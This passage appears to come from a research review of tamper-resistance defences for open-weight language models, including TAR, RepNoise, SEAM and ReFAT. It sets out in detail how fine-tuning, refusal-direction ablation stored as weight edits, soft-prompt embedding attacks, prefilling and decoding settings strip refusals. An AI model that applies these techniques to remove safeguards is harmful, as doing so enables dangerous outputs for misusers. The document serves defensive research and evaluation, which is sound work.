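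For TAR, they repeated three attacks of 1,000 steps each, also with five seeds. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought accuracy to about 45%. The published numbers were again within the range of the new results, but the best run of each attack raised accuracy from about 25% to over 60%.

An attacker can run fine-tuning several times and keep the best result. If one run succeeds with probability p, then at least one of n independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p were only 20%, ten runs would give an 89% chance of success. Qi and colleagues estimate that a 1,000-step run takes up to about 9 × 10^17 computing operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly 7 × 10^23, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Ten runs would therefore use about one eighty-thousandth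 of the original training compute, well within what TAR's threat model allows.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to the data-loading software, which had replaced their chosen seeds with a default seed. As a result, the test attacks shuffled their data only into orders already used in the simulated attacks during TAR's training. The apparent resistance at 1,000 steps had depended on the order of the examples, which people don't normally list as a property of an attack.

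Qi and colleagues then replaced the inventors' training programs with a standard one from Hugging Face. The RepNoise program had trained the model to predict the question and the filler tokens that pad short examples, as well as the harmful answer. With the standard program, set to train on the answer alone, the attack was more reliable and made the RepNoise model as harmful as the undefended one. They also found that about three quarters of the questions in the RepNoise test set appeared in the training and attack data. The defence still failed when they repeated the attack with separate sets, so this overlap doesn't explain the failure.

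### Why a gentler start defeated TAR

Most of the attacks in the TAR paper applied the full learning rate from the first step. Qi and colleagues instead raised the rate slowly from near zero and later let it decline, as is common in ordinary fine-tuning. With this schedule and the standard training program, the attack consistently restored most of the model's accuracy on hazardous biology, without noticeably more computation.

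To find out why, Qi and colleagues plotted the gradients and the attacker's loss during an attack. With the original schedule, the gradients in the first few steps were enormous and the loss jumped. They suspect that this pushes the weights so far that the attacker ends up with a broken model. With smaller first steps, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero. If they are right, TAR's resistance came at least partly from making the start of training unstable, so anyone who stabilized it, for whatever reason, would get past the defence.

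This is close to the behaviour that Tamirisa and colleagues tried to avoid when they rejected the more obvious outer loss. They maintain that the entropy loss works as intended. In one long test attack, the model's entropy stayed near its maximum for about the first 200 steps, and across different seeds the attacker's loss stayed high for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks. But if the first few updates wrecked the model, its loss could also stay high for hundreds of steps, so these observations don't rule out the other explanation. A 500-step attack with the gentler schedule would help settle the question, but Qi and colleagues ran theirs for 1,000 steps.

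LoRA had already broken TAR in the original paper. Qi and colleagues confirmed this by comparing two attacks that differed only in whether they updated all the weights or trained an adapter, and the adapter largely removed the safeguard. The original paper reported LoRA's success in its detailed results but did not mention it in its main claim. The headline figure was an average over 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two brought it to 70%, for example, the average would be about 28%. That would look like a nearly perfect defence, even though anyone using LoRA could defeat it. H_A(b), the greatest harm within a budget, would be 70%.

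The revised paper still reports an average, now across 26 attacks including two LoRA runs, but it acknowledges that robustness to such methods varies. Tamirisa and colleagues expect future work could fix this by adding the missing attacks to the rehearsals, and their success with the two-stage attack suggests that this might work. However, the developer would still have to anticipate each gap before release, while the attacker can look for new ones afterwards.

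### A safeguard that depended on how the question was asked

The first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released had another weakness, which could be exploited without any training. The usual way to score WMDP is to give the model a plain question and check which of the four answer letters it rates as the most likely next token. The model scored close to chance on this test. Its accuracy rose above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions into the chat format it was built for, let it answer freely, and had people or another AI model identify which option it had chosen.

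Both the format and the method of reading the answer contributed to the low score. When Qi and colleagues used the chat format but still compared the four letters, accuracy was between 30% and 35%. With the plain format, adding a single marker at the start of the text raised accuracy from 24% to about 40%. The weights were the same throughout, so much of the knowledge that the standard test failed to detect must still have been in the model. A tester who saw only the first score would have blamed any later recovery on the attacker.

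The cause was a mistake in TAR's training data. The harmless text, which is supposed to preserve the model's abilities, contained a lot of biology that the model was meant to lose. Tamirisa and colleagues removed the biology and trained a second model with the same method. The second model's accuracy no longer rose with the chat format, but it did worse on harmless biology. When asked what microbiology is, it produced unrelated fragments in several languages.

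Both models had lost abilities that the original tests didn't measure. The table gives Qi and colleagues' results as percentages, except in the last row, which shows how unnatural the answers are, as scored by another language model (higher is worse).

| Test | Undefended model | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
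| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Unnaturalness of answers about harmless biology | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

The TAR models score about ten points lower than the undefended model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and a developer might accept that loss. On GSM8K, which requires written solutions to word problems, they lose almost all their accuracy. If a utility constraint required at least 90% of the undefended model's GSM8K score, the TAR models would fail it before anyone attacked them.

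### From thousands of steps to hundreds

According to Qi and colleagues, the first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The revised abstract claims resistance "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning", and the revised paper's standard test attack lasts 500 steps. The method did not change between versions, so the claimed number of steps fell because the tests improved.

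The revised claim is easier to defend because it no longer covers attacks of 1,000 steps, where the failures across random seeds happened. But the number of steps is only one part of the attack budget, and the narrower claim still has exceptions at 500 steps, the most important being LoRA. A developer could rely on a more exact, though less impressive, claim that the safeguard withstands most full-parameter attacks of 500 steps.

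This kind of defence may be inherently vulnerable to longer attacks. When Tamirisa and colleagues increased the length of the rehearsed attacks from 8 to 64 steps, the attacker's loss stayed high for longer but still fell in the end. Longer rehearsals require more computing, and after release an attacker can train for longer than the developer rehearsed.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested this idea on newer defences. They reviewed fifteen, including RepNoise and TAR, and argue that each is designed against a limited form of attack, such as a small shift of the weights or a short simulated attack. They then applied six of the fifteen, not including RepNoise or TAR, to four open-weight models and ran LoRA attacks at three learning rates, for 72 runs in all. Each attack made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. In every run, the model was more harmful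 at the end than at release. On Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 for harmfulness, and the undefended model scored 0.528.

Even a tiny increase in harmfulness makes a model "more harmful than at release". The smallest increase was 0.022, which hardly counts as a broken defence. A defence called VAA kept one model, Zephyr, below a harmfulness score of 0.07 throughout, though it also left that model with much less general ability than the undefended version (0.425 against 0.664). Some other attacks made a model more harmful but also less capable, and several of these defences are designed to cause that loss of capability. Zloczower and colleagues used one seed per run and tested only LoRA. Their study shows that resistance to a short adapter attack seldom carries over to a long one, but it doesn't show how the same defences would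 do against full fine-tuning.

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that defences installed before release may share limits against attackers who adapt. That seems likely for the methods tested so far, but tests of six defences against one type of attack can't establish it for all future defences.

### When harmless training weakens a safeguard

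Hossain and colleagues cite several studies of accidental tampering and point out that adapters have made fine-tuning available to many more people. Harmless training probably weakens safeguards because the training loss rewards only the new task and doesn't penalize weaker refusals.

The TAR models seem to be an example of work on one safeguard damaging another. Their makers trained them to lose hazardous knowledge, and the first one then fulfilled 58.3% of the harmful requests in a general test, compared with 22.2% for the undefended model. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may have lost some of its earlier refusal training.

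Harmless fine-tuning doesn't always make a model more harmful, but it can make the model easier to attack later. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned models on five harmless tasks that involve turning data into sentences, and neither the ordinary model nor the RepNoise model became more harmful. But an attack that had raised the ordinary model's harmfulness to 0.47 before this training raised it to between 0.55 and 0.75 afterwards, depending on the task. For the RepNoise model, harmfulness after the same attack rose from 0.08 to 0.27 with one of the five tasks and did not rise with the other four. A test run right after the harmless training would have missed these increases.

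Other harmless data weakened RepNoise's protection more. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 examples without any harmful questions, and it largely recovered its ability to answer harmful ones. They tried two datasets, one that trains the model to adopt an obedient persona and one made up of ordinary instructions that an earlier method had selected because such examples tend to break safeguards. A business would be unlikely to assemble either by chance, so the result is better evidence about attackers who want to avoid suspicion than about accidents. Rosati and colleagues had tried similar attacks and reported that RepNoise could mitigate them, another result that did not hold when the set-up changed.

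The evidence on TAR is mixed in the same way. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biology model on economics texts. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Qi and colleagues instead fine-tuned on the harmless biology text that TAR's training was supposed to preserve, and accuracy on hazardous biology largely came back. The two experiments differ in subject, learning rate and schedule, so they don't show which difference mattered. A firm could undo the safeguard without noticing by fine-tuning a TAR model on harmless biology, though fine-tuning on economics may be safe.

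Qi and colleagues conclude that TAR, like other unlearning methods, hid the knowledge rather than removing it. In some runs, fine-tuning on biology text also restored the model's accuracy on chemical security and cybersecurity. Learning harmless biology might help a model work out answers about hazardous biology, but a biology text can hardly teach those other subjects.

### What a partial defence is worth

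Qi and colleagues still credit the two defences as early progress and accept that they may make attacks harder in some cases. They also say that a defence which works only under a weaker threat model, such as one limited to well-meaning users, can be useful if its developers state that limit, much as a safe's rating specifies which tools it withstands and for how many minutes.

The results with different seeds show why the threat model matters. Suppose that one kind of fine-tuning removes a safeguard in one run out of five. An attacker will repeat the run until it works, which takes five attempts on average. A firm that fine-tunes the model once for its own purposes, with no wish to remove anything, keeps the safeguard four times out of five. This resistance adds little work for the attacker but greatly reduces the firm's risk of an accident. However, Tamirisa and colleagues mention that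 a TAR model may lose much of its general ability if some hazardous text slips into the training data, so such firms would have to check their data more carefully than users of an ordinary model.

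## Is changing a model's activations different from changing its weights?

RepNoise and TAR are defences against training, but an attacker can instead change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while answering a question. Che and colleagues count this as tampering, while Tamirisa and colleagues define tampering as a change to the weights. For the best-known activation change, the difference is mostly where the change is stored, because an attacker can write the same change into the weights with one matrix multiplication per layer component.

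### Hooks, steering vectors and the refusal direction

A user can attach an activation hook to one part of a running model. Each time that part produces an output, the hook receives it and can record it or replace it with a changed version before the rest of the model continues. The weight files stay the same, so comparing them with the developer's originals shows no difference.

The simplest change is to add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made such a vector for refusal. They took 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, ran each on harmful and on harmless instructions, and subtracted one average from the other:

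r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

Adding r to the activations at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three ways yoga benefits physical health, with the explanation that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Removing r has the opposite effect. If r is scaled to length 1, the number rᵀy measures how far an activation y points along r, and

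y′ = y − r(rᵀy)

deletes that part of y and keeps everything at right angles to it. This is refusal ablation. When Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and to every token, the models answered many of the harmful requests they had refused before.

The method needs examples of harmful requests but no harmful answers, and it involves no training. Applying it to a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $5 in computing. It did little damage to general ability. Llama 3 70B's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell consistently across models, and Llama 3 70B's went from 61.8% to 59.5%. Arditi and colleagues suspect that this is because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes come close to what the models had learned to refuse.

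For the ablated Llama 2 7B, the success rate depended heavily on the system prompt, which is not part of the weights. The model fulfilled 22.6% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench collection with its standard system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content, and 79.9% without the prompt. For Qwen 7B, the prompt made little difference (79.2% with it and 74.8% without). Someone who runs a model at home can delete the system prompt, so Llama's 79.9% is the relevant figure for an open-weight release.

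### The same ablation as a weight edit

Suppose part of a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and a hook then removes r from the output. Writing I for the identity matrix, which changes nothing it multiplies,

Wx − r(rᵀWx) = (I − rrᵀ)Wx = W′x, where W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W.

The right-hand side needs no hook, so the attacker can compute W′ once, save it in place of W, and get the same output for every x.

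A two-dimensional case can be checked by hand. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let W = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged. For the input x = (1, 2), the layer's output is Wx = (2, 2).

A hook computes rᵀWx = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8, subtracts 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.68, 2.24) from Wx, and returns (0.32, −0.24).

The weight edit replaces W with W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W. The rows of I − rrᵀ are (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), so the rows of W′ are (1.28, −0.48) and (−0.96, 0.36). Then W′x = (1.28 − 0.96, −0.96 + 0.72) = (0.32, −0.24).

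In a real model, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and ablation removes r from that total. Suppose the total was (1, 0) before this layer and the layer brings it to (3, 2). A hook that removes r from the sum returns (0.96, −0.72). Editing W alone gives (1, 0) + (0.32, −0.24) = (1.32, −0.24), which still has a component of 0.6 along r from earlier layers. To match the hook, the attacker has to edit the earlier layers too, which changes their contribution to (0.64, −0.48) and the sum to (0.96, −0.72). Arditi and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent if the attacker edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the embedding table, and every bias added to those outputs.

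A layer's bias is a constant added to its output for every input, and a steering vector is a constant that a hook adds to every token. If a layer computes Wx + b and a hook adds v, the result is Wx + (b + v), so the attacker can store b + v as the new bias.

Some interventions remove a component and add a constant. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) set the refusal component to its average value on harmless prompts, because setting it to zero had made models noticeably worse in small early trials. If that average were 0.5 in the example, the hook would return (0.32, −0.24) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.62, 0.16). The removal goes into W′ and the constant goes into the bias.

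If a safeguard fails when somebody attaches one of these hooks, it also fails against the matching weight edit. A claim that the safeguard survives changes to the weights is then false, even if the definition of tampering excludes changes to activations.

### What only a hook can do

The equivalence holds for interventions that treat every input alike, but a hook can treat inputs differently. For example, a hook might remove r only when the component along r is above 2. For x = (1, 2) the component is 2.8, so the hook returns (0.32, −0.24) as before. For half that input, (0.5, 1), the layer's output is (1, 1) and the component is 1.4, so the hook leaves the output unchanged. But a matrix that turns (1, 2) into (0.32, −0.24) must turn (0.5, 1) into (0.16, −0.12), so no choice of W′ reproduces this hook. Adding a bias doesn't help, because an input of zero still gives an output of zero with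 the hook, so the bias would have to be zero. The same is true of a hook that acts only on certain tokens or only after the model has written its first sentence. An attacker could try to train similar behaviour into the weights, but that would be fine-tuning, with its usual drawbacks.

Even a constant steering vector can be awkward to store in a model's weights. The Llama models, like many others, have no bias where the vector would go, so the attacker has to either add one, which changes the model's architecture as well as its weights, or keep using the hook.

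Whether a weight edit can match an activation edit also depends on the directions removed. Arditi and colleagues remove one direction everywhere, whereas *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes a separate refusal direction for each layer. If a hook removes a different direction from the whole residual stream after each layer, the second layer may still read a component that the hook deletes only after that layer. Changing the matrices that write to the stream can't match the hook exactly, because the stream carries earlier contributions forward by addition, with no weights to edit at that point.

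A hook, by contrast, can imitate any weight edit by returning what the edited layer would have computed. A claim that covers arbitrary hooks is therefore broader than one that covers arbitrary weight edits, although both cover refusal ablation in its original form.

### Inputs that no text can produce

An attacker can also interfere before the first layer, where the model's inputs normally come from the fixed list of vectors in its embedding table. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, kept all the weights frozen and appended a few vectors of their own to the embedded request. They started from arbitrary values and adjusted them step by step, using gradients, to minimize

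loss(model(request, e), target)

where e stands for the added vectors and the target is an opening that agrees to the request. The method resembles fine-tuning, except that the gradient changes the input and not the model. Since e can take any value, the search is also much easier than looking for a harmful string of real tokens. Attacks tailored to a single request needed nine steps on average, about four orders of magnitude fewer than comparable searches over text.

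The same vectors can work for many requests. Schwinn and colleagues trained one set for Llama 2 on a quarter of a collection of harmful instructions and tested it on the rest. It succeeded on 88.8% of them after 30 training steps and on 93.6% after 90. Fine-tuning took 50 steps to reach 88.8% and needed about four times as much memory. These rates count any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and nobody checked whether the content was correct, so they measure the loss of refusal better than danger.

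Embedding attacks also recovered knowledge that unlearning was supposed to have removed. A version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter answered 3.6% of 55 questions about the books correctly, compared with 34.5% for the ordinary model. The best embedding attack raised the unlearned model's accuracy to 30.9%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the ordinary model's, because the attacked model got credit if any of its many attempts contained the right answer, while the ordinary model had one attempt per question. But even many attempts would be very unlikely to produce the right names and plot details by chance, so the unlearned model probably still contained some of that knowledge.

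An embedding attack that adds a fixed set of vectors to every request can be treated as either a change to the model or an unusual prompt. The attacker could store the vectors as new rows in the embedding table, give each row a token number, and put those tokens at the end of every request. The weights would then have changed, but the model would receive the same numbers as when the attacker supplied the vectors directly. A weights-only definition of tampering therefore covers this kind of attack only if the attacker stores the vectors in the weights. If the attacker computes new vectors for every request, there is no single edit to store.

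### SEAM, a model that breaks when trained

TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents a different defence, SEAM, which lets the attacker's training go ahead but is designed to make that training ruin the model.

SEAM compares two gradients. One, g_a, comes from the loss on harmful answers, and an attacker follows it downhill. The other, g_b, comes from the loss on harmless answers. The self-destructive loss is the cosine of the angle between them,

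L_sd = cos(g_a, g_b),

and minimizing it pushes the two gradients towards opposite directions. To see why this sets a trap, suppose the attacker takes a small step of size η against g_a. The loss on harmless answers changes by about

−η g_aᵀg_b = −η |g_a| |g_b| cos(g_a, g_b).

When the cosine is negative, this change is positive, so each step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else.

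The full loss is L_ul + α L_up + β L_sd. The unlearning term L_ul makes the model worse at harmful answers from the start, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage in taking them. L_up trains the model to give refusals, which also protected its general ability. Without L_up, the model did little better than guessing even before an attack. Attacks no longer reduced the model's ability when Wang and colleagues left out L_sd. Computing the exact gradient of L_sd would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so they estimate it from gradients at slightly shifted weights.

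In one test, Llama 2 7B was trained with SEAM on seven categories of harmful content and then attacked with data from the others. The most aggressive attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 5.0% to 77.5% and barely affected its general ability. The SEAM model could no longer produce sensible text after the attack, so its harmfulness score was 0.0% and its ability score fell from 50.9% to 26.6%.

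SEAM did less well against the gentlest attack in the same test, which left the defended model with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and an ability score of 49.7%. The undefended model's harmfulness score reached 27.1%. Wang and colleagues elsewhere call a model compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its ability is above 30%, so by their rule this attack narrowly succeeded.

SEAM's threat model assumes that the attacker has full access to the weights but uses it for fine-tuning, with control over settings such as the learning rate. This limits the protection SEAM can offer. It makes the model collapse when training follows the gradient of the harmful loss, and refusal ablation doesn't follow that gradient. Ablation deletes one direction in a single step, so there is no reason to expect it to trigger the collapse.

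### Ablation against SEAM and TAR

Kuo, Smith and Yadav tried this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They trained SEAM and TAR versions of several small models to refuse harmful requests, then attacked them with refusal ablation, with prefilling and with both. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from HarmBench and two other collections that Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled in their main comparison, as judged by another language model.

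| Requests | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | Undefended | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
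| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

On BeaverTails, ablation raised SEAM from 2% to 73%, not far below the undefended model, and TAR from 5% to 26%. Prefilling did much less at this size but was stronger on some smaller models. A SEAM version of Qwen with 1 to 2 billion parameters went from 1% to 34% with prefilling alone and to 63% with both attacks. For SEAM on Llama 3B, prefilling reached 20%, ablation 41% and the combination 80%, so testing each attack separately would have missed much of the danger. In some rows of the table, the combination did worse than ablation alone, but an attacker would leave out the prefill in those cases.

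Kuo and colleagues describe both as attacks at inference time, meaning while the model runs. But they carried out the ablation by permanently editing weight matrices, one layer at a time. The definition by Tamirisa and colleagues therefore already covers the attack that got past TAR, but their tests didn't include it. The claim for SEAM is narrower, because Wang and colleagues define the attack as fine-tuning. Even if their results are right, a developer can learn little from them about an attacker who doesn't train the model.

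Kuo and colleagues' headline numbers come from a generous scoring rule. They edited each of the model's 32 layers at three strengths, producing 96 edited models, and counted a request as fulfilled if any of the 96 gave a harmful answer. This favours the attacker and gives the judge 96 chances to wrongly flag a harmless answer. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it would flag at least one of 96 for 62% of requests. Errors on the same request are probably far from independent, but a fair comparison would still give the unedited model 96 attempts too.

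Kuo and colleagues address part of this problem by testing smaller budgets. When they chose a single edit in advance, using separate requests, SEAM still fulfilled 58% of the BeaverTails requests. That result doesn't depend on repeated attempts, and an attacker could publish this one edited model. The same procedure brought TAR to only 6%, about its rate without an attack. On AdvBench, one chosen edit brought SEAM to 84% and TAR to 30%. The choice of edit can matter a lot. On HarmBench, one edit brought SEAM to 8%, and the best of five brought it to 90%.

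The case against SEAM is therefore solid, but the figures for TAR need more care because they are inconsistent. In the comparison of budgets, the full search of 96 edits gives 26% on BeaverTails, as in the main table, but 68% rather than 62% on AdvBench and 77% rather than 33% on HarmBench. The two HarmBench figures can't describe the same experiment, because five randomly chosen edits gave 52%, and trying more edits can't lower the result when success with any one of them counts. The 77% is more plausible because it fits the rest of its series, but only a correction or a rerun could settle the question. SEAM's figures for the 8B model agree in both places, but those for the 1B Llama model don't, and its result for ablation on BeaverTails appears as 23%, 38% and 43% in different tables.

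TAR's rate on HarmBench was oddly high even before the attack, at 29% against 7% for the undefended model. The TAR model had become worse at refusing, as outside testers had earlier found with TAR models trained to lose hazardous biology knowledge. Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions, with rehearsed attacks of 4 to 16 steps rather than the 64 used in the original work on hazardous knowledge. They also trained SEAM on TAR's data instead of SEAM's own. Supporters of either method could fairly ask for a repeat on models that its inventors had trained.

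The choice of judge matters at least as much. In a separate experiment on BeaverTails, Kuo and colleagues used a different judge, BeaverDam-7B, and ablation reached 98% for SEAM and 83% for TAR. If that judge is more accurate, TAR's apparent advantage is small. The model family matters too. On models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, ablation brought TAR to 16% on Llama, 26% on Qwen and 76% on Gemma. Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR often holds up better because it keeps harmful and harmless requests further apart in its activations. Their evidence is a set of plots in which the groups look better separated, which is suggestive but doesn't explain the Gemma result.

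### Safeguards from earlier in training

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* extends these attacks to other safeguards. It tests them on Qwen3.5-9B, on a version of Llama 3.2 1B with a self-destructive safeguard, and on SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers worked on safety during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Harmful responses rose substantially. Because SafeLM was among the models tested, working on safety earlier evidently does not guarantee protection against attacks that involve no training.

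The developer's choices during pretraining seem to affect how well a model withstands refusal ablation. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) applied refusal ablation to ten models, seven of them checkpoints from safety pretraining, and compared each with its original. Models whose only protection was training to refuse were the most fragile. Those that combined filtering for safe data with rephrased documents and tags on harmful content were partly robust. That makes sense, because ablation removes the refusal direction but can't add knowledge the model never learned.

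### Training a model to refuse without the refusal direction

Developers can also simulate ablation during training, as TAR simulates fine-tuning. ReFAT, a defence by Yu and colleagues, trains a model to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction from its activations in some of the training passes, so the model has to learn other ways to recognize a harmful request. Because the direction shifts as the weights change, ReFAT recomputes it every few steps. It removes the direction only during training, not when people later use the model.

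The table shows the percentage of harmful requests fulfilled under the ablation attack, averaged over three automatic judges. Ordinary refusal training used the same data without the ablation.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

ReFAT reduced general ability only slightly, with Llama 3's MMLU score falling from 65.9% to 65.2%. It also helped against several kinds of jailbreak prompts, and Yu and colleagues have a good explanation. They found that successful jailbreaks shift a model's activations away from the refusal direction, much as ablation does, and that most attacks stopped working when they restored the refusal component. The exceptions included prompts that led the model to answer in Italian or in very colloquial English, probably because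 Yu and colleagues had computed the direction from ordinary English instructions.

The ReFAT model that Hossain and colleagues tested failed under fine-tuning as badly as the other models did. ReFAT withstands ablation fairly well but not fine-tuning, whereas SEAM does roughly the reverse. A developer could call either of them tamper-resistant by choosing the test it withstands.

Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which can be added to SEAM or TAR. During training, ART finds the layer where ablation would most help the model produce harmful answers, and edits that layer in a temporary copy. It then computes an adjustment that would make the edited copy worse at producing harmful answers and applies it to the original weights, as TAR does. A second loss preserves acceptable answers.

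On a Gemma model with a billion parameters, ART lowered ablation's success rate on BeaverTails from 93% to 49% for the undefended model, from 80% to 64% for SEAM and from 76% to 55% for TAR. When the attacker added prefilling to the ablation, ART lowered the rate for SEAM only from 76% to 68%. These results are hard to compare with ReFAT's, which look much better, because Kuo and colleagues let the attacker pick the best of many edits for each request, while Yu and colleagues applied one fixed recipe.

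Both defences simulate the removal of a direction computed in one particular way, and later research suggests that there are others. According to the review of earlier work in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 types of refusal, such as refusing an unsafe request or an unclear one, and finds a distinct direction for each. Some components of refusal remained after ablation. That could help a defender, since refusal is harder to remove with one edit when a model has several routes to it. But a model that still refuses after losing one direction may stop refusing when an attacker removes a different one, or several together.

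## Do decoding rules and prefilled answers count as tampering?

Refusal ablation changes what a model computes. Someone who runs a model at home can instead change the decoding rule, which the software uses to pick each token from the model's scores. This requires no training and changes neither the weights nor the computation, and some decoding changes get past refusals about as well as ablation does.

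### Ways of choosing the next token

The simplest rule, greedy choice, always takes the token with the highest score. Most other rules draw a token at random after a temperature setting flattens or sharpens the probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that temperature alone leaves even absurd tokens some chance of being chosen, so software usually adds a cut-off. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p, typically 0.9 to 0.95, so the group shrinks when a few tokens have most of the probability.

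Users can also add a fixed number, called a bias, to a particular token's score, or ban the token outright. To force an output format, the software bans every token that would break a given grammar, such as the rules of a programming language. With prefilling, the user writes the first words of the answer and the model continues from there. The software can also run a second model on the same text and mix the two sets of scores.

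Suppose only two tokens can begin the answer to a harmful request. One starts a refusal and has a score of 2, and the other starts to comply and has a score of 0. At temperature 1, the chance of compliance is 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%. Temperature 2 halves both scores, which raises the chance to 1 / (1 + e), or about 27%. If a user stays at temperature 1 but asks ten times, the chance of at least one complying start is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. Greedy decoding always picks the refusal token, so asking repeatedly makes no difference.

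The table applies other rules to the same two tokens, at temperature 1 unless it gives another value.

| Rule | Chance of a complying first token | Could a fixed edit to the weights replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 27% | Yes, by halving the output matrix |
| Greedy choice | 0% | Nearly, by making the output matrix very large |
| Top-p with p = 0.8 | 0% | No |
| Bias of +2 for the complying token | 50% | Yes, as an output bias |
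| Ban on the refusing token | 100% | Nearly, as a large negative bias |
| Format that excludes the refusing token | 100% | No |
| Prefilled complying token | 100% | No |
| Equal mix with a second model that scores the tokens 0 and 4 | 73% | Only by building in the second model |

The settings also affect one another. At temperature 1, the refusing token has a probability of 88%, so a top-p of 0.8 keeps only that token. At temperature 2, its probability falls to 73%, so the same top-p also keeps the complying token.

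### Which rules could be stored in the weights

A typical model computes its scores as z = Wh, where h is the last layer's list of activations for the current token and W is the output matrix. Dividing the scores by a temperature T gives

z / T = (W / T)h,

so an attacker can divide W by T once, save the file, and leave the temperature setting at 1. (Some models also use W as their embedding table. There the attacker can scale h just before it reaches W instead.) A constant bias b gives Wh + b, which is a layer with an output bias. If the model has no such bias, the attacker has to add one, as with steering vectors.

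Top-k and top-p sampling can't be reproduced by a fixed change to W or b, because the tokens they remove depend on the scores at each step. The same is true of a grammar, which depends on everything the model has written so far, and of prefilling, which applies only at the start of an answer.

The weights-only definition by Tamirisa and colleagues therefore counts halving the output matrix as tampering but not setting the temperature to 2, although the two changes produce the same probabilities. A tester who uses greedy decoding could also miss the edit to the matrix, because halving all the scores doesn't change their order, so the answers stay the same.

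### What varied settings do to refusals

In 2023, Huang and colleagues got harmful answers out of safety-trained open models by varying the temperature, top-k and top-p. Qi, Panda and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama 2 7B in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). The model normally fulfilled almost no harmful requests. With varied settings and repeated sampling, it fulfilled 54.9% of the requests in one collection and 84.3% of those in the collection Huang and colleagues had used.

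Newer models' refusals seem to hold up better. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the worked example on seven open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three Gemma 4 models. For each model, they collected the requests it refused under greedy choice and drew ten answers to each request. Depending on the model, 3% to 17% of these requests got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal at temperature 1, and 15% to 38% did at temperature 2. These percentages measure missing refusals rather than harm, and some of the refused requests were harmless.

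The worked example's figure of 72% for ten tries assumed the same odds for every request. At temperature 2, about 15% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers were not coherent refusals. If every request had the same 15% chance on each try, ten tries would have got past about 80% of the refusals. The measured figure was 28%. Gibberish explains part of the gap, because it counts toward the 15% but not toward the 28%, which includes only coherent answers. The rest of the gap suggests that the model refuses most requests consistently and is inconsistent only on a minority.

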